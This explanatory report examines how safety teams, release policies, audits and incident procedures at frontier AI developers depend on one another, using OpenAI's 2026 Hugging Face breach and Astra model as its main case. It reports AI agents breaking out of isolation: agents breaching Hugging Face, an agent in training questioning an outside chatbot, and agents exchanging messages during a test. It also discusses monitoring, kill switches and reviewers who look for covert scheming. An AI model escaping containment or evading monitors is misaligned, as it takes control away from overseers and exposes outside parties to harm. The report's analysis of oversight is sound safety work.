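# How internal safety, release and audit institutions at frontier AI developers interact and fail together

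## Safety teams, release policies, audits and incident procedures, and what each needs from the others

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Inside such a company, four standing institutions are meant to keep a model from doing serious harm. A safety team tests models for dangerous abilities or behaviour and designs the safeguards. A release policy states in writing what evidence and which safeguards a model needs before more people may use it. An audit commitment is a promise that someone other than the staff responsible will check whether the safeguards work and whether the company follows its own rules. An incident procedure sets out how staff should notice, escalate, stop, investigate and disclose unwanted events.

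Each of the four needs information from the other three. Executives who apply a release policy need test results, and testers need to know which abilities the policy treats as dangerous. Auditors need records, and the people who set the policy's thresholds need reports of earlier incidents. OpenAI had reason to examine these links in July 2026, when its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Over the following four months, OpenAI announced a rewrite of its release policy, a new internal route for reporting safety problems, and agreements with four outside organisations to examine its work.

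### What each institution does, and what it can stop

OpenAI's safety team includes specialists in cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement (the use of AI to speed up AI research). Their leaders all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). OpenAI gave this account in August 2026 to rebut a Financial Times report that it had dissolved its Preparedness team, which judged whether models could pose catastrophic risks, and moved that team's senior people into other teams. Both accounts may be partly right. The specialists still report to the same person, and the dispute is over whether they still form one unit with one responsibility.

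Jain's superior is Mia Glaese, vice-president for research and safety. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's report *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* describes how she took charge of the safety department in July 2026, when its previous leader, Johannes Heidecke, left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, defended the merger by saying that safety engineers would have a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions. That would be a real improvement, since a tester who first sees a model a week before launch can change little. The drawback is that the head of safety now has a superior who must also deliver research. In either arrangement, the safety team mainly produces evidence, and other people have the formal power to hold a model back.

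A release policy depends on testers to supply evidence, a committee or an officer to interpret its text, and executives to make decisions under it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that also tests frontier models, surveyed the twelve companies that had such a policy. All twelve policies describe safeguards for deployment. Nine contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must add protection, and nine contain conditions for halting a deployment. Eight contain conditions for halting development, so the other four published policies set no point at which training must stop.

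California now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework of this kind. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, but that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The frameworks' wording contributes to this uncertainty. They found that most of the twelve companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for the most serious steps, including pausing development, and that readers cannot tell who makes the final decision or has a veto.

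Either an internal audit unit or an outside reviewer can do the checking that an audit commitment requires. An internal audit unit is separate from the departments it examines and reports to the board on whether controls work. An outside reviewer who works on the developer's premises with access to non-public material is called an embedded assessor. When Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management, seven got zero for internal audit. They scored documents, so a company may have an audit unit that its framework doesn't mention, but readers outside the company can't count on that.

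OpenAI has gone further with outside reviewers. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four, whose tasks ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists:

- Apollo Research examines whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch it.
- METR assesses alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.
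- Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire analyses models while they are still in training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

The reviewers' chief lever is what they publish.

Of the four institutions, the incident procedure has the most immediate power to stop something. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, outlines an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff decide whether the event counts as a safety incident, grade its severity and notify the appropriate internal teams. Response teams then contain it and investigate its root cause, scope and impact. After that, the company determines whether it must tell the authorities. OpenAI "may" also conduct a retrospective to record lessons "if needed". The framework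 does not name the head of the response teams or the executive they report to. It lists employee escalation as a channel, but *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the company was rolling out a new process for reporting safety issues internally. That suggests the existing channel was not enough.

### One model on its way through OpenAI

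OpenAI's assessment of its model Astra in August and September 2026 shows most of the steps in its decision process. The rules are in the company's release policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers severe harm. OpenAI defines this as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level significantly increases existing dangers and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented danger and needs adequate safeguards starting in development.

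Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release must go through the process. So must any agent that only OpenAI's own staff will use, if it substantially advances what such systems can do. The policy therefore covers some internal deployment, which is the use of a model by the developer's own people and systems.

OpenAI's staff first run automated tests and compare the scores with thresholds set in advance. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. They treat the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, since better tools may bring out more later. If doubt remains, OpenAI can add a "deep dive", which can involve attacks on the model by human experts, laboratory studies, or outside evaluations.

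The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company. The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for more research. Its members serve one year at a time. An earlier account, *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, names the SAG's chair as Sandhini Agarwal, who had then been at the company for five years, and quotes a spokesperson who said that a reorganisation had put all safety governance under the SAG.

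Astra needed the extra research. OpenAI first judged that the model might be Critical in cybersecurity and paused work on it. From 7 August, the company monitored all of Astra's tool use, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical, the first it had placed at that level. OpenAI found that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

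If a model crosses a threshold, staff must also write a Safeguards Report. In it, they list the ways severe harm could occur, match each with a safeguard, give evidence of how well the safeguard works, and estimate the remaining risk. The SAG then recommends deployment, asks for further tests, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes better ones or narrower conditions of use.

The SAG's role ends with its recommendation. OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the release decision and accepts the remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and chair, and it may decide without the SAG, which OpenAI says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". By November 2026, the company required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage of development. Its wording about the SAG had become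 looser by then, or at least covered more decisions less precisely. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, oversees leadership. Zico Kolter chairs it, and the OpenAI Foundation describes its remit as safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. The Dutch technology site Tweakers reported in *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* that OpenAI had turned the SSC into an independent board committee with power to delay a release until the model met safety criteria. Under the 2025 framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The power to veto a release therefore comes at the very end of the process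 and belongs to people who do not work in the company day to day.

### Who decides at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which was in force at the end of 2025 and which the company has since rewritten, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, and they informed the board. The officer was still a member of management. But the officer had both the duty to apply the policy and a part in the decision, whereas OpenAI's SAG can only advise. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% on their criterion for an executive risk officer. Three other companies got 25% for a vaguer mention of something similar, and the median was zero.

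Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which METR surveyed, uses "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. At these levels, a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. When a model reaches one, a corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Compared with OpenAI's framework, DeepMind's ties release more closely to a single document and makes it harder for an outsider to identify the person who approved the release.

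### What each supplies to the others

In the table below, each row shows what one institution supplies and each column shows which institution receives it.

| From ↓ to → | Safety team | Release policy | Audit commitment | Incident procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety team** | – | Test results and an estimate of remaining risk, for the release decision | Test methods, models to examine, and staff who can explain both | Monitoring alerts, and a judgement of what the model is able to do |
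| **Release policy** | The list of abilities to test for, and a reason for the company to wait for the answer | – | A written standard against which to compare conduct | Criteria for which models need monitoring and when work must stop |
| **Audit commitment** | Gaps in the tests that their designers overlooked | Evidence on whether the company kept to its rules | – | A check on whether alarms work and whether staff completed the repairs |
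| **Incident procedure** | Real cases that the tests did not predict | Findings for revising thresholds and reopening past approvals | Logs, timelines and a record of who decided what | – |

OpenAI has written several of these links into its rules. If there is evidence that a safeguard is not working as expected, the company must review whether its safeguards are sufficient. For models under the European rules, a serious incident can require OpenAI to update the report that justified the model's release. OpenAI also promises to assess the Frontier Governance Framework at least once a year, taking into account incidents elsewhere in the industry, and to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. The Preparedness Framework helps auditors by requiring OpenAI to document the reports that reach the SAG, along with the group's decision and its reasoning.

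The Hugging Face breach shows what happens when the top right cell of the table is wrong. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that got out. Constantin reported the explanation of Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. Assessing a model's abilities is the safety team's job, and a mistake there left the incident procedure without an alarm. The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to computing costs, so developers have a continuing reason to reserve it for models that they believe, based on the tests, are dangerous.

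Findings have also fed back into policy. On 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because of the breach and Astra's cyber ability. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Its draft guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practice and incident investigation in one document, which would make someone explicitly responsible for several cells of the table. However, OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, and it was still working on the framework that would codify the practice.

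### Rule, power and information

To work, an institution needs a rule that states what has to happen, the power to make it happen when someone senior would prefer otherwise, and the information to see that the rule applies. It can look complete on an organisation chart without having all three. OpenAI's arrangements include examples of each one without the other two.

The SAG has a rule to apply and receives the test results, but it cannot block a release. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, subject to limits for very sensitive material, and may report a suspected breach of the framework, but neither right lets them block a release.

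The board has the power to oversee OpenAI's leadership, but under the framework its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) gets its reports and information from the same leaders whose decisions it reviews. This oversight still has value because the committee can demand the information it wants. However, directors have no reason to ask for the file on a problem they have no reason to suspect, so the quality of their oversight depends on a flow of information they do not control.

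Outside assessors are meant to supply independent information, but they too need the company's permission to get much of it. Apollo Research may not have a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it unless OpenAI has already approved that employee or Apollo brings the company in first, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that employees are the ones who tell reviewers what they are missing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak with more employees and that they have a process for getting company statements about things they learn informally. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces terms that are stricter about publication.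 Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers would learn that something is missing but not what it is.

In Astra's case, OpenAI's leaders had the power to decide and a good deal of information about the model by late August, but they lacked a rule for deciding. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber ability until it has specified sufficient safeguards, and it doesn't list any. OpenAI had expected to update the text before any model got that far, and it announced the rewrite two weeks before it placed Astra at the Critical level. As with releases, the SAG recommends changes to the framework and leadership decides. The executives with the most to gain from continuing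 work on Astra therefore also had the final say, below the board, on what would make continuing acceptable. They may have written a demanding standard, but nobody else below the board could require one.

These distinctions matter when choosing a repair. A stricter threshold would not have helped with a model whose ability the company had misjudged, and better monitoring does not stop executives from overruling a committee. People who study such arrangements disagree about how far the effects of such a defect spread. Some think the institutions make up for one another, so that serious harm requires all of them to fail, an idea engineers call defence in depth. Others think one weak institution weakens the rest, because each relies on what the others supply. A third view is that a shared pressure, such as the need to release models before competitors do, weakens them all together, which engineers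 call common-cause failure.

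## The case that several safeguards make up for one another's failures

Defenders of layered safeguards accept that every safeguard sometimes fails. Testers overlook some of a model's abilities, executives misjudge evidence, and more spending cannot prevent every such mistake. But they argue that a company with several safeguards can be far safer than one relying on the best of them alone, provided the safeguards seldom fail at the same time.

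The British psychologist James Reason came up with the best-known image for this idea, and *Patient safety in dentistry* dates it to 1990. A row of barriers stands between a hazard and the people it could hurt, and each barrier has weaknesses, like the holes in a slice of Swiss cheese. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that the holes open and close at random, and harm follows only when they all line up. The image spread so widely that the safety expert Ronald Westrum, testifying before a US advisory committee in 2000, recalled a conference where six speakers in a row had shown it.

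According to *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations*, Reason counted two kinds of failure as holes. Active failures are errors or violations by front-line workers, and latent failures are poor management decisions or flawed designs. At an AI developer, an engineer who dismisses an alert commits an active failure, while a manager who decided months earlier not to monitor a class of models created a latent one. Latent failures are a bigger problem for the argument for layers, because a single management decision can open holes in several slices.

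The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes the same approach in its report on mitigations, the protective measures that developers apply to their models. These include training that shapes a model's behaviour, monitoring, and limits on who can use a model and what it can access. Each has known weaknesses, so developers typically combine several. Sandboxing, or running a model in a closed-off environment, limits the harm it can do even if the other safeguards fail. The Forum also notes that a model with more reliable behaviour might need fewer access restrictions, so the approach is designed to let strength in one safeguard make up for weakness in another.

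The Forum's report covers technical measures but not risk governance or safety culture, so the case that institutions make up for one another's failures rests on an analogy with technical safeguards. An audit can catch a bad release decision much as monitoring can catch a failed sandbox. The analogy is reasonable, although managers can bargain with an auditor but not with a network filter.

### OpenAI's four layers

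OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, is based on defence in depth. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists the four layers as alignment, isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring and response. If one layer fails, OpenAI expects the others to prevent the harm, reduce it, or alert someone who can step in. The company had recent reason to want more than one layer, because the breach of Hugging Face had shown that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports.

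OpenAI changes which safeguards it relies on most as a model moves from training to internal use to public release. During training, when nobody yet knows how well the model is aligned, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once employees use the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. Isolation then offers much less protection, so OpenAI relies on alignment, automated filters and monitoring. After public release, it also runs investigations to find misuse across many accounts.

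The best example in OpenAI's favour is an incident on 20 September 2026, when an agent in training got around its isolation and questioned an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocks.

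So a second safeguard quickly caught the failure of the first, but stopping the agent took much longer than noticing it. OpenAI's post also describes a central "Control Room" that can end a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function into a particular program. If the Control Room becomes unavailable, frontier models used in research stop producing output, so its failure doesn't leave them running unguarded.

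### What four safeguards are worth

Suppose, for illustration, that a company has four safeguards and that each misses one hazard in ten. A miss includes cases where staff notice the hazard but lack the power to stop it. If the misses are independent, meaning that one safeguard's miss doesn't change the chance that another will miss, the chance that all four miss is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 0.01%. A single safeguard would have to catch 9,999 hazards in every 10,000 to do as well.

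Physical engineers learned long ago to distrust this multiplication. Knight and Leveson, two computer scientists whose own experiment comes up below, mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Reliability engineers often allow for such cases with the beta-factor model. It divides each component's failures into a share, called beta (β), that comes from a cause disabling all the components together, and a remainder that arises separately. For *n* safeguards that each miss a fraction *p* of hazards:

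joint miss rate ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ

If four safeguards each have a miss rate of 10%, and a tenth of each one's misses have a shared cause, their joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.09⁴, or about 1%. That is a hundred times the rate under independence, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause. The next table gives the joint miss rate for different numbers of safeguards, each with a miss rate of 10%.

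| Safeguards | No shared cause | 1% of misses shared | 10% of misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.08% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.20% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.01% |

In the right-hand column, adding the second safeguard brings nearly all of the reduction in the joint rate, and adding the fourth barely lowers it. Halving the separate misses would leave the joint rate at about 1%, whereas halving the shared misses would lower it to about 0.5%. A manager with money for either a fifth safeguard or a search for common causes should therefore choose the search, even before considering the political scientist Scott Sagan's objection that extra safeguards can create new dangers.

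A defender of layered safeguards can accept all of this, because four safeguards with a shared weakness still miss only a tenth as many hazards as one does. The beta-factor model is also rather pessimistic, since it assumes that every shared cause disables all the safeguards, when a real one might disable two and leave two working. But it is too optimistic in another way, because it leaves out safeguards that rely on one another's output, which need a different calculation.

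### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers had a practical reason to ask how often separate efforts fail together, because some of them were relying on N-version programming. In this method, several people write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions at once and accepts the majority answer. Advocates argued that each version could then be less reliable than a single program would have to be. One suggested buying the software by mail order from hobbyists.

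Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, were each asked to write a program that read simulated radar data, checked fifteen conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work among themselves, and answered questions by email to avoid giving accidental hints.

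Every program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, because a common set could have removed the same mistakes from all of them. They then ran the programs on one million random inputs. For each input, they compared each program's 241 results with those of a reference program that had already run on several million test cases, and recorded any discrepancy as a failure.

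The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs, a figure calculated from the paper's test statistic. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

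Shared teaching does not explain the result, because the common failures involved programs from both universities. Inexperience does not fully explain it either, because the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Oak Ridge, made several mistakes that others also made. In one common mistake, more than one student forgot a possible arrangement of the points when checking whether three points lie in a straight line. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed whenever the second did.

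Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students attacked the study. They called its programming process casual, its tests inadequate and its problem too small to allow much variety. They also maintained that their own experiments had given different results. Nearly five years after first reporting the experiment, Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered them point by point:

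- The 200 tests were an entry requirement for the experiment, and the students had already tested their own work. The programs failed less often than those in any of the UCLA experiments with published failure rates.
- The UCLA study that supposedly contradicted theirs had counted identical faults, and Knight and Leveson could find no sign that it had tested independence. Different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can still make both fail on the same input.
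- UCLA's specification ran to 64 pages because it prescribed much of the design, and this left programmers with less room to differ than the shorter one had.

This is one side's account of a bitter argument. Still, Knight and Leveson could point to a NASA-led team, which included one of their critics, John Kelly. That team had collected the same kind of data from 20 programs written at four universities and had also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The strongest remaining criticism is that all these experiments used students and small programs. Knight and Leveson themselves said that their result might not extend to other applications.

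Their figures show that redundancy helped. A single program failed on average 0.07% of the time, while a majority vote among three failed 0.004% of the time, roughly one-seventeenth as often. If the failures had been independent, the same programs' records imply that the vote would have failed nearer 0.0001% of the time. Anyone who assumed independence would have correctly expected three programs to be safer than one, but would have underestimated the failure rate of the three by a factor of more than thirty.

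Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of any problem are simply harder, so people make mistakes in the same places even if they have nothing else in common. Suppose, for illustration, that nine hazards in ten are ordinary and each of four safeguards misses 5% of them, while the tenth is hard and each safeguard misses it 55% of the time. Each safeguard still misses 10% of hazards overall, but the chance that all four miss is 0.9 × 0.05⁴ + 0.1 × 0.55⁴, or about 0.9%. That is almost as bad as the beta-factor result, even though there is no common cause to find and remove. A new model with an unexpected ability may well be a hard case for testers, monitors and auditors alike.

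### What independence would require of a company

For institutions, independence means separate information, budgets, superiors and methods. A single company can give its institutions different methods and a good deal of separate information, but it can separate their budgets and superiors only up to the level of its board.

Two reviewers who rely on the same test report provide less protection than two who work from separate evidence. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and the board's committee all start from the safety team's results. This dependence has lessened since the breach, because OpenAI now monitors every internal use of frontier models that involves tools, according to 日本時事新聞. An alarm about such use no longer depends on testers first judging a model dangerous. Any employee can also propose an incident for publication, but if people disagree about whether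 to publish it, the Safety Advisory Group decides, and that group may have already reviewed the model.

Outside reviewers can add information of their own if they see raw material instead of summaries. ITPro reports that OpenAI gives its four assessors unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation requires. An assessor with this access can reach a conclusion that no one at OpenAI had drawn. OpenAI still supplies the material, so the assessors are not fully independent of the company.

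Separate budgets would prevent the people a safeguard delays from cutting its staff or computing power. A company could set the safety team's and the auditors' funds for several years and have the board approve them directly, without going through a research executive. But all the money would still come from the same business, so a bad year could shrink every safeguard at once.

Safeguards inside one company can also fail together because they share superiors. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of managers whom more senior managers can overrule. Internal auditors who report to the board avoid that problem, but every safeguard in the company ultimately answers to the board, so directors who misunderstand a risk can weaken them all.

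Methods are the easiest of the four to vary. OpenAI has groups of its strongest models attack its own containment to look for gaps, which is very different from scoring a model on a set of questions or reading its logs. The experiment with the 27 programs is a reason not to assume that separate teams will differ enough on their own. Knight and Leveson contrasted hoping that chance would provide variety with the practice of hardware designers, who look for common causes of failure and change their designs to remove them. A developer could do the same by asking, for each way a model might cause harm, which tests, alarms and audits depend on the same assumption.

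One such assumption may be built into the tools. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a monitor can be another instance of the model it watches, and two instances of one model probably share many weaknesses. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), which returns to the old debate, observes that language models have also made it cheap to produce many versions of a program. Those versions do not necessarily differ from one another, however. The Forum also warns of human blind spots. Internal testers know the model's design and training but may share their organisation's biases, whereas specialist outside testers bring experience from several developers, which a company cannot produce for itself.

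### What should happen when one institution fails

If defence in depth works, when one institution fails, another should usually catch the problem before it does harm, and this can be checked against the record. In the illustrative case with fully independent safeguards, the other three would all miss the problem too in only one in a thousand such failures. If a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, that rises to about one in ten. Even under this pessimistic assumption, another safeguard should catch the problem about nine times out of ten. A much lower rate would mean that far more of the misses have a shared cause than the safeguards' designers suppose.

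Checking the prediction requires a count of the safeguard failures that led to no harm, which companies have had little reason to publish. OpenAI now says that it investigates any safeguard failure, whether or not harm resulted, and discloses it where possible and appropriate. ITPro reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That figure could support either side. It would be evidence for defence in depth if OpenAI's own institutions stopped most of the alleged incidents, but if outsiders stopped them, or the agents merely happened to do nothing harmful, the company was lucky rather than protected by its safeguards.

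## The case that one weak institution weakens the others

Layers of protection work best when each can stop a hazard independently, but at a frontier developer, people in one institution often depend on what another has told them. An executive can't hold back a model over a danger that the testers missed, and an auditor can't ask about an incident that nobody recorded. People who stress this dependence expect a defect in one institution to weaken the others.

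### Four steps in a row

For a warning inside a developer to lead to action, a tester or a monitoring system has to detect something odd, the staff on call have to judge it serious, a manager has to pass it up, and an executive has to act. If each step works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the warning leads to action about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and fails about 34% of the time. Four independent barriers that each work 90% of the time, any of which could stop the hazard alone, would all fail only 0.01% of the time.

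The gap matters most when one institution is much worse than the others.

| State of the four institutions | Chain: the warning fails | Barriers: the hazard passes all four |
|---|---|---|
| All work 90% of the time | 34% | 0.01% |
| One works 50% of the time, three work 90% | 64% | 0.05% |
| One never works, three work 90% | 100% | 0.1% |

A useless barrier still leaves three good ones, while a useless link stops every warning.

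The same arithmetic can be used to compare repairs. A fifth, equally reliable approval step would raise the chain's failure rate to 41%, so adding another signature after a missed warning makes the next miss more likely. A second, separate channel for the same warnings would lower the rate to about 12%, and giving each step a second person who can complete it alone would lower it to about 4%.

These figures assume that the failures are independent. If all four institutions always failed together, the chain and the barriers would each fail 10% of the time. A shared cause therefore makes barriers fail more often than they would if failures were independent, and chains less often. A real developer has some of each structure. A monitoring alarm can stop an agent without any committee, but a release decision depends almost entirely on test results that other people produced.

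### Five ways weakness spreads

The simplest way for one weak institution to weaken the others is for evidence to go missing. Everyone who acts later can then follow the rules and still decide wrongly, as when OpenAI underestimated one model and so left it without monitoring. Such gaps are hard to notice because a committee that hears of no danger cannot tell from that whether its model is harmless or evidence is missing. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied NASA, called the failure of communication between an organisation's layers "structural secrecy". Despite the term, nobody has to hide anything on purpose.

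The scope of one rule can also determine what the other institutions cover. If a release policy applies only to models meant for public release, testers have no deadline for a research model and auditors have no standard to check it against. OpenAI never meant to release the main model in the Hugging Face breach, so its policy would have covered that model only if someone had judged it a substantial advance.

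Unlike spare engines or brakes, people may also relax when they know that others are checking. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that hiring more guards for American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001 could make the sites less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints his explanation of "social shirking", in which people do less because they expect colleagues to do the work. He also described overcompensation, where an organisation that feels safer takes more risks and cancels the gain in safety. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had reviewed without noticing that its switches were apparently upside down.

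It is unclear how strong this effect is. In Sagan's numerical example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Four guards together are then 76% effective, and six are useless. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that no public data showed how strong such effects were. If each new guard instead lowers the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, four guards are about 92% effective, and with a 5% reduction they are about 98% effective. Bunn added that a larger force might perform better per guard, because people who expect to win are more likely to stand and fight.

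Ghaffarzadegan simulated a guard force using Sagan's ideas in *How a System Backfires*. Shirking made the force less efficient and worsened the harm from guards who secretly worked for the attackers, but overcompensation alone did not make the policy backfire. This suggests that a fourth institution is worth less than a simple calculation implies, though still worth having. OpenAI ran the cyber tests that led to the breach without its usual filters, in environments that were supposed to have no internet access. That may have been a sensible division of labour, but it required staff to check the isolation as carefully as if nothing else protected the outside world.

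Weakness also spreads, more slowly, when people revise rules to fit what they already do. Vaughan made this argument in her 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in January 1986 after cold weather caused the two rubber seals in a booster joint to fail. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* credits the book with popularising the phrase "normalization of deviance". When engineers see something the design does not allow for and the shuttle returns safely, they widen their idea of what is acceptable and judge the next anomaly against that wider standard. This affects the other institutions because an auditor who compares conduct with the revised rule will find that everyone complied.

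Sagan accepted that the Challenger managers followed their rules but asked why they did not demand more time. He attributed this to overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they have a backup. Four senior managers at Thiokol, the company responsible for the boosters, had supported a postponement, and all four changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that the joint had a backup seal. Vaughan's and Sagan's explanations can both be right, since years of tolerated damage could make a backup seem more reassuring than it should. OpenAI's decision to rewrite its Preparedness Framework just before it classified Astra as Critical would be normalisation if the new version required less than the old one for the same model.

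Finally, staff may grade an incident too low for anyone to learn from it. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to agents that were exchanging messages during a test, and advised that the test did not need to stop. When an incident gets a low grade, the safety team does not add the behaviour to its tests, executives do not reconsider a threshold, and an auditor who samples only serious incidents does not review it. If nobody is responsible for considering such incidents together, staff may also treat ten in a month as separate small problems.

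### When auditors check the paperwork

An audit should interrupt this process by having someone look for what the others missed. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power gives a reason to doubt that it will. Auditors can rarely examine all of a large organisation's work, so they examine the controls over it. Managers respond by producing records that are easy to audit. The auditor may then certify that the controls exist and the forms are complete, even though the quality of the work has hardly changed.

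An auditor could confirm that an AI developer had written a Capabilities Report for each model, discussed it in committee and recorded the reasons for its decision, even if the testers had missed a model's most dangerous ability. The certificate would then do some harm, because directors who might have asked questions would see it as a reason not to. Power's argument applies less to an auditor who repeats some of the tests or interviews the people who ran them. It can also be taken too far, since missing paperwork is often the first sign that the work wasn't done.

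### How NASA failed to photograph Columbia's wing

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke apart on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight* describes three separate attempts by engineers to have the military photograph the wing while the shuttle was in orbit.

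The engineers who reviewed the launch film made the first request the day after launch. A contractor's manager made the second on behalf of worried employees. Rodney Rocha made the third for the team analysing the damage, which he co-chaired. He asked in an email, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" He sent the request through his own engineering department, outside the mission's chain of command, and shuttle managers saw it as an engineer's wish rather than an operational need.

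Two managers who had heard the earlier requests contacted the Defense Department, which began to prepare. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, then asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures. None knew of an official one. She never asked the team analysing the damage, and NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. The analysts, who had made their own request, thought managers had considered and refused it.

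The analysts needed the pictures because their other evidence was poor. They used a computer model that engineers had calibrated on debris of about three cubic inches, and the foam was roughly 400 times larger. The model predicted damage deeper than the shuttle's protective tiles, but the analysts discounted this because the model usually overestimated damage. Managers would not seek pictures until the analysts proved there was a danger, which the analysts could not do without pictures. Ham also argued that nothing could be done about any damage. The board found that managers believed this without having studied it.

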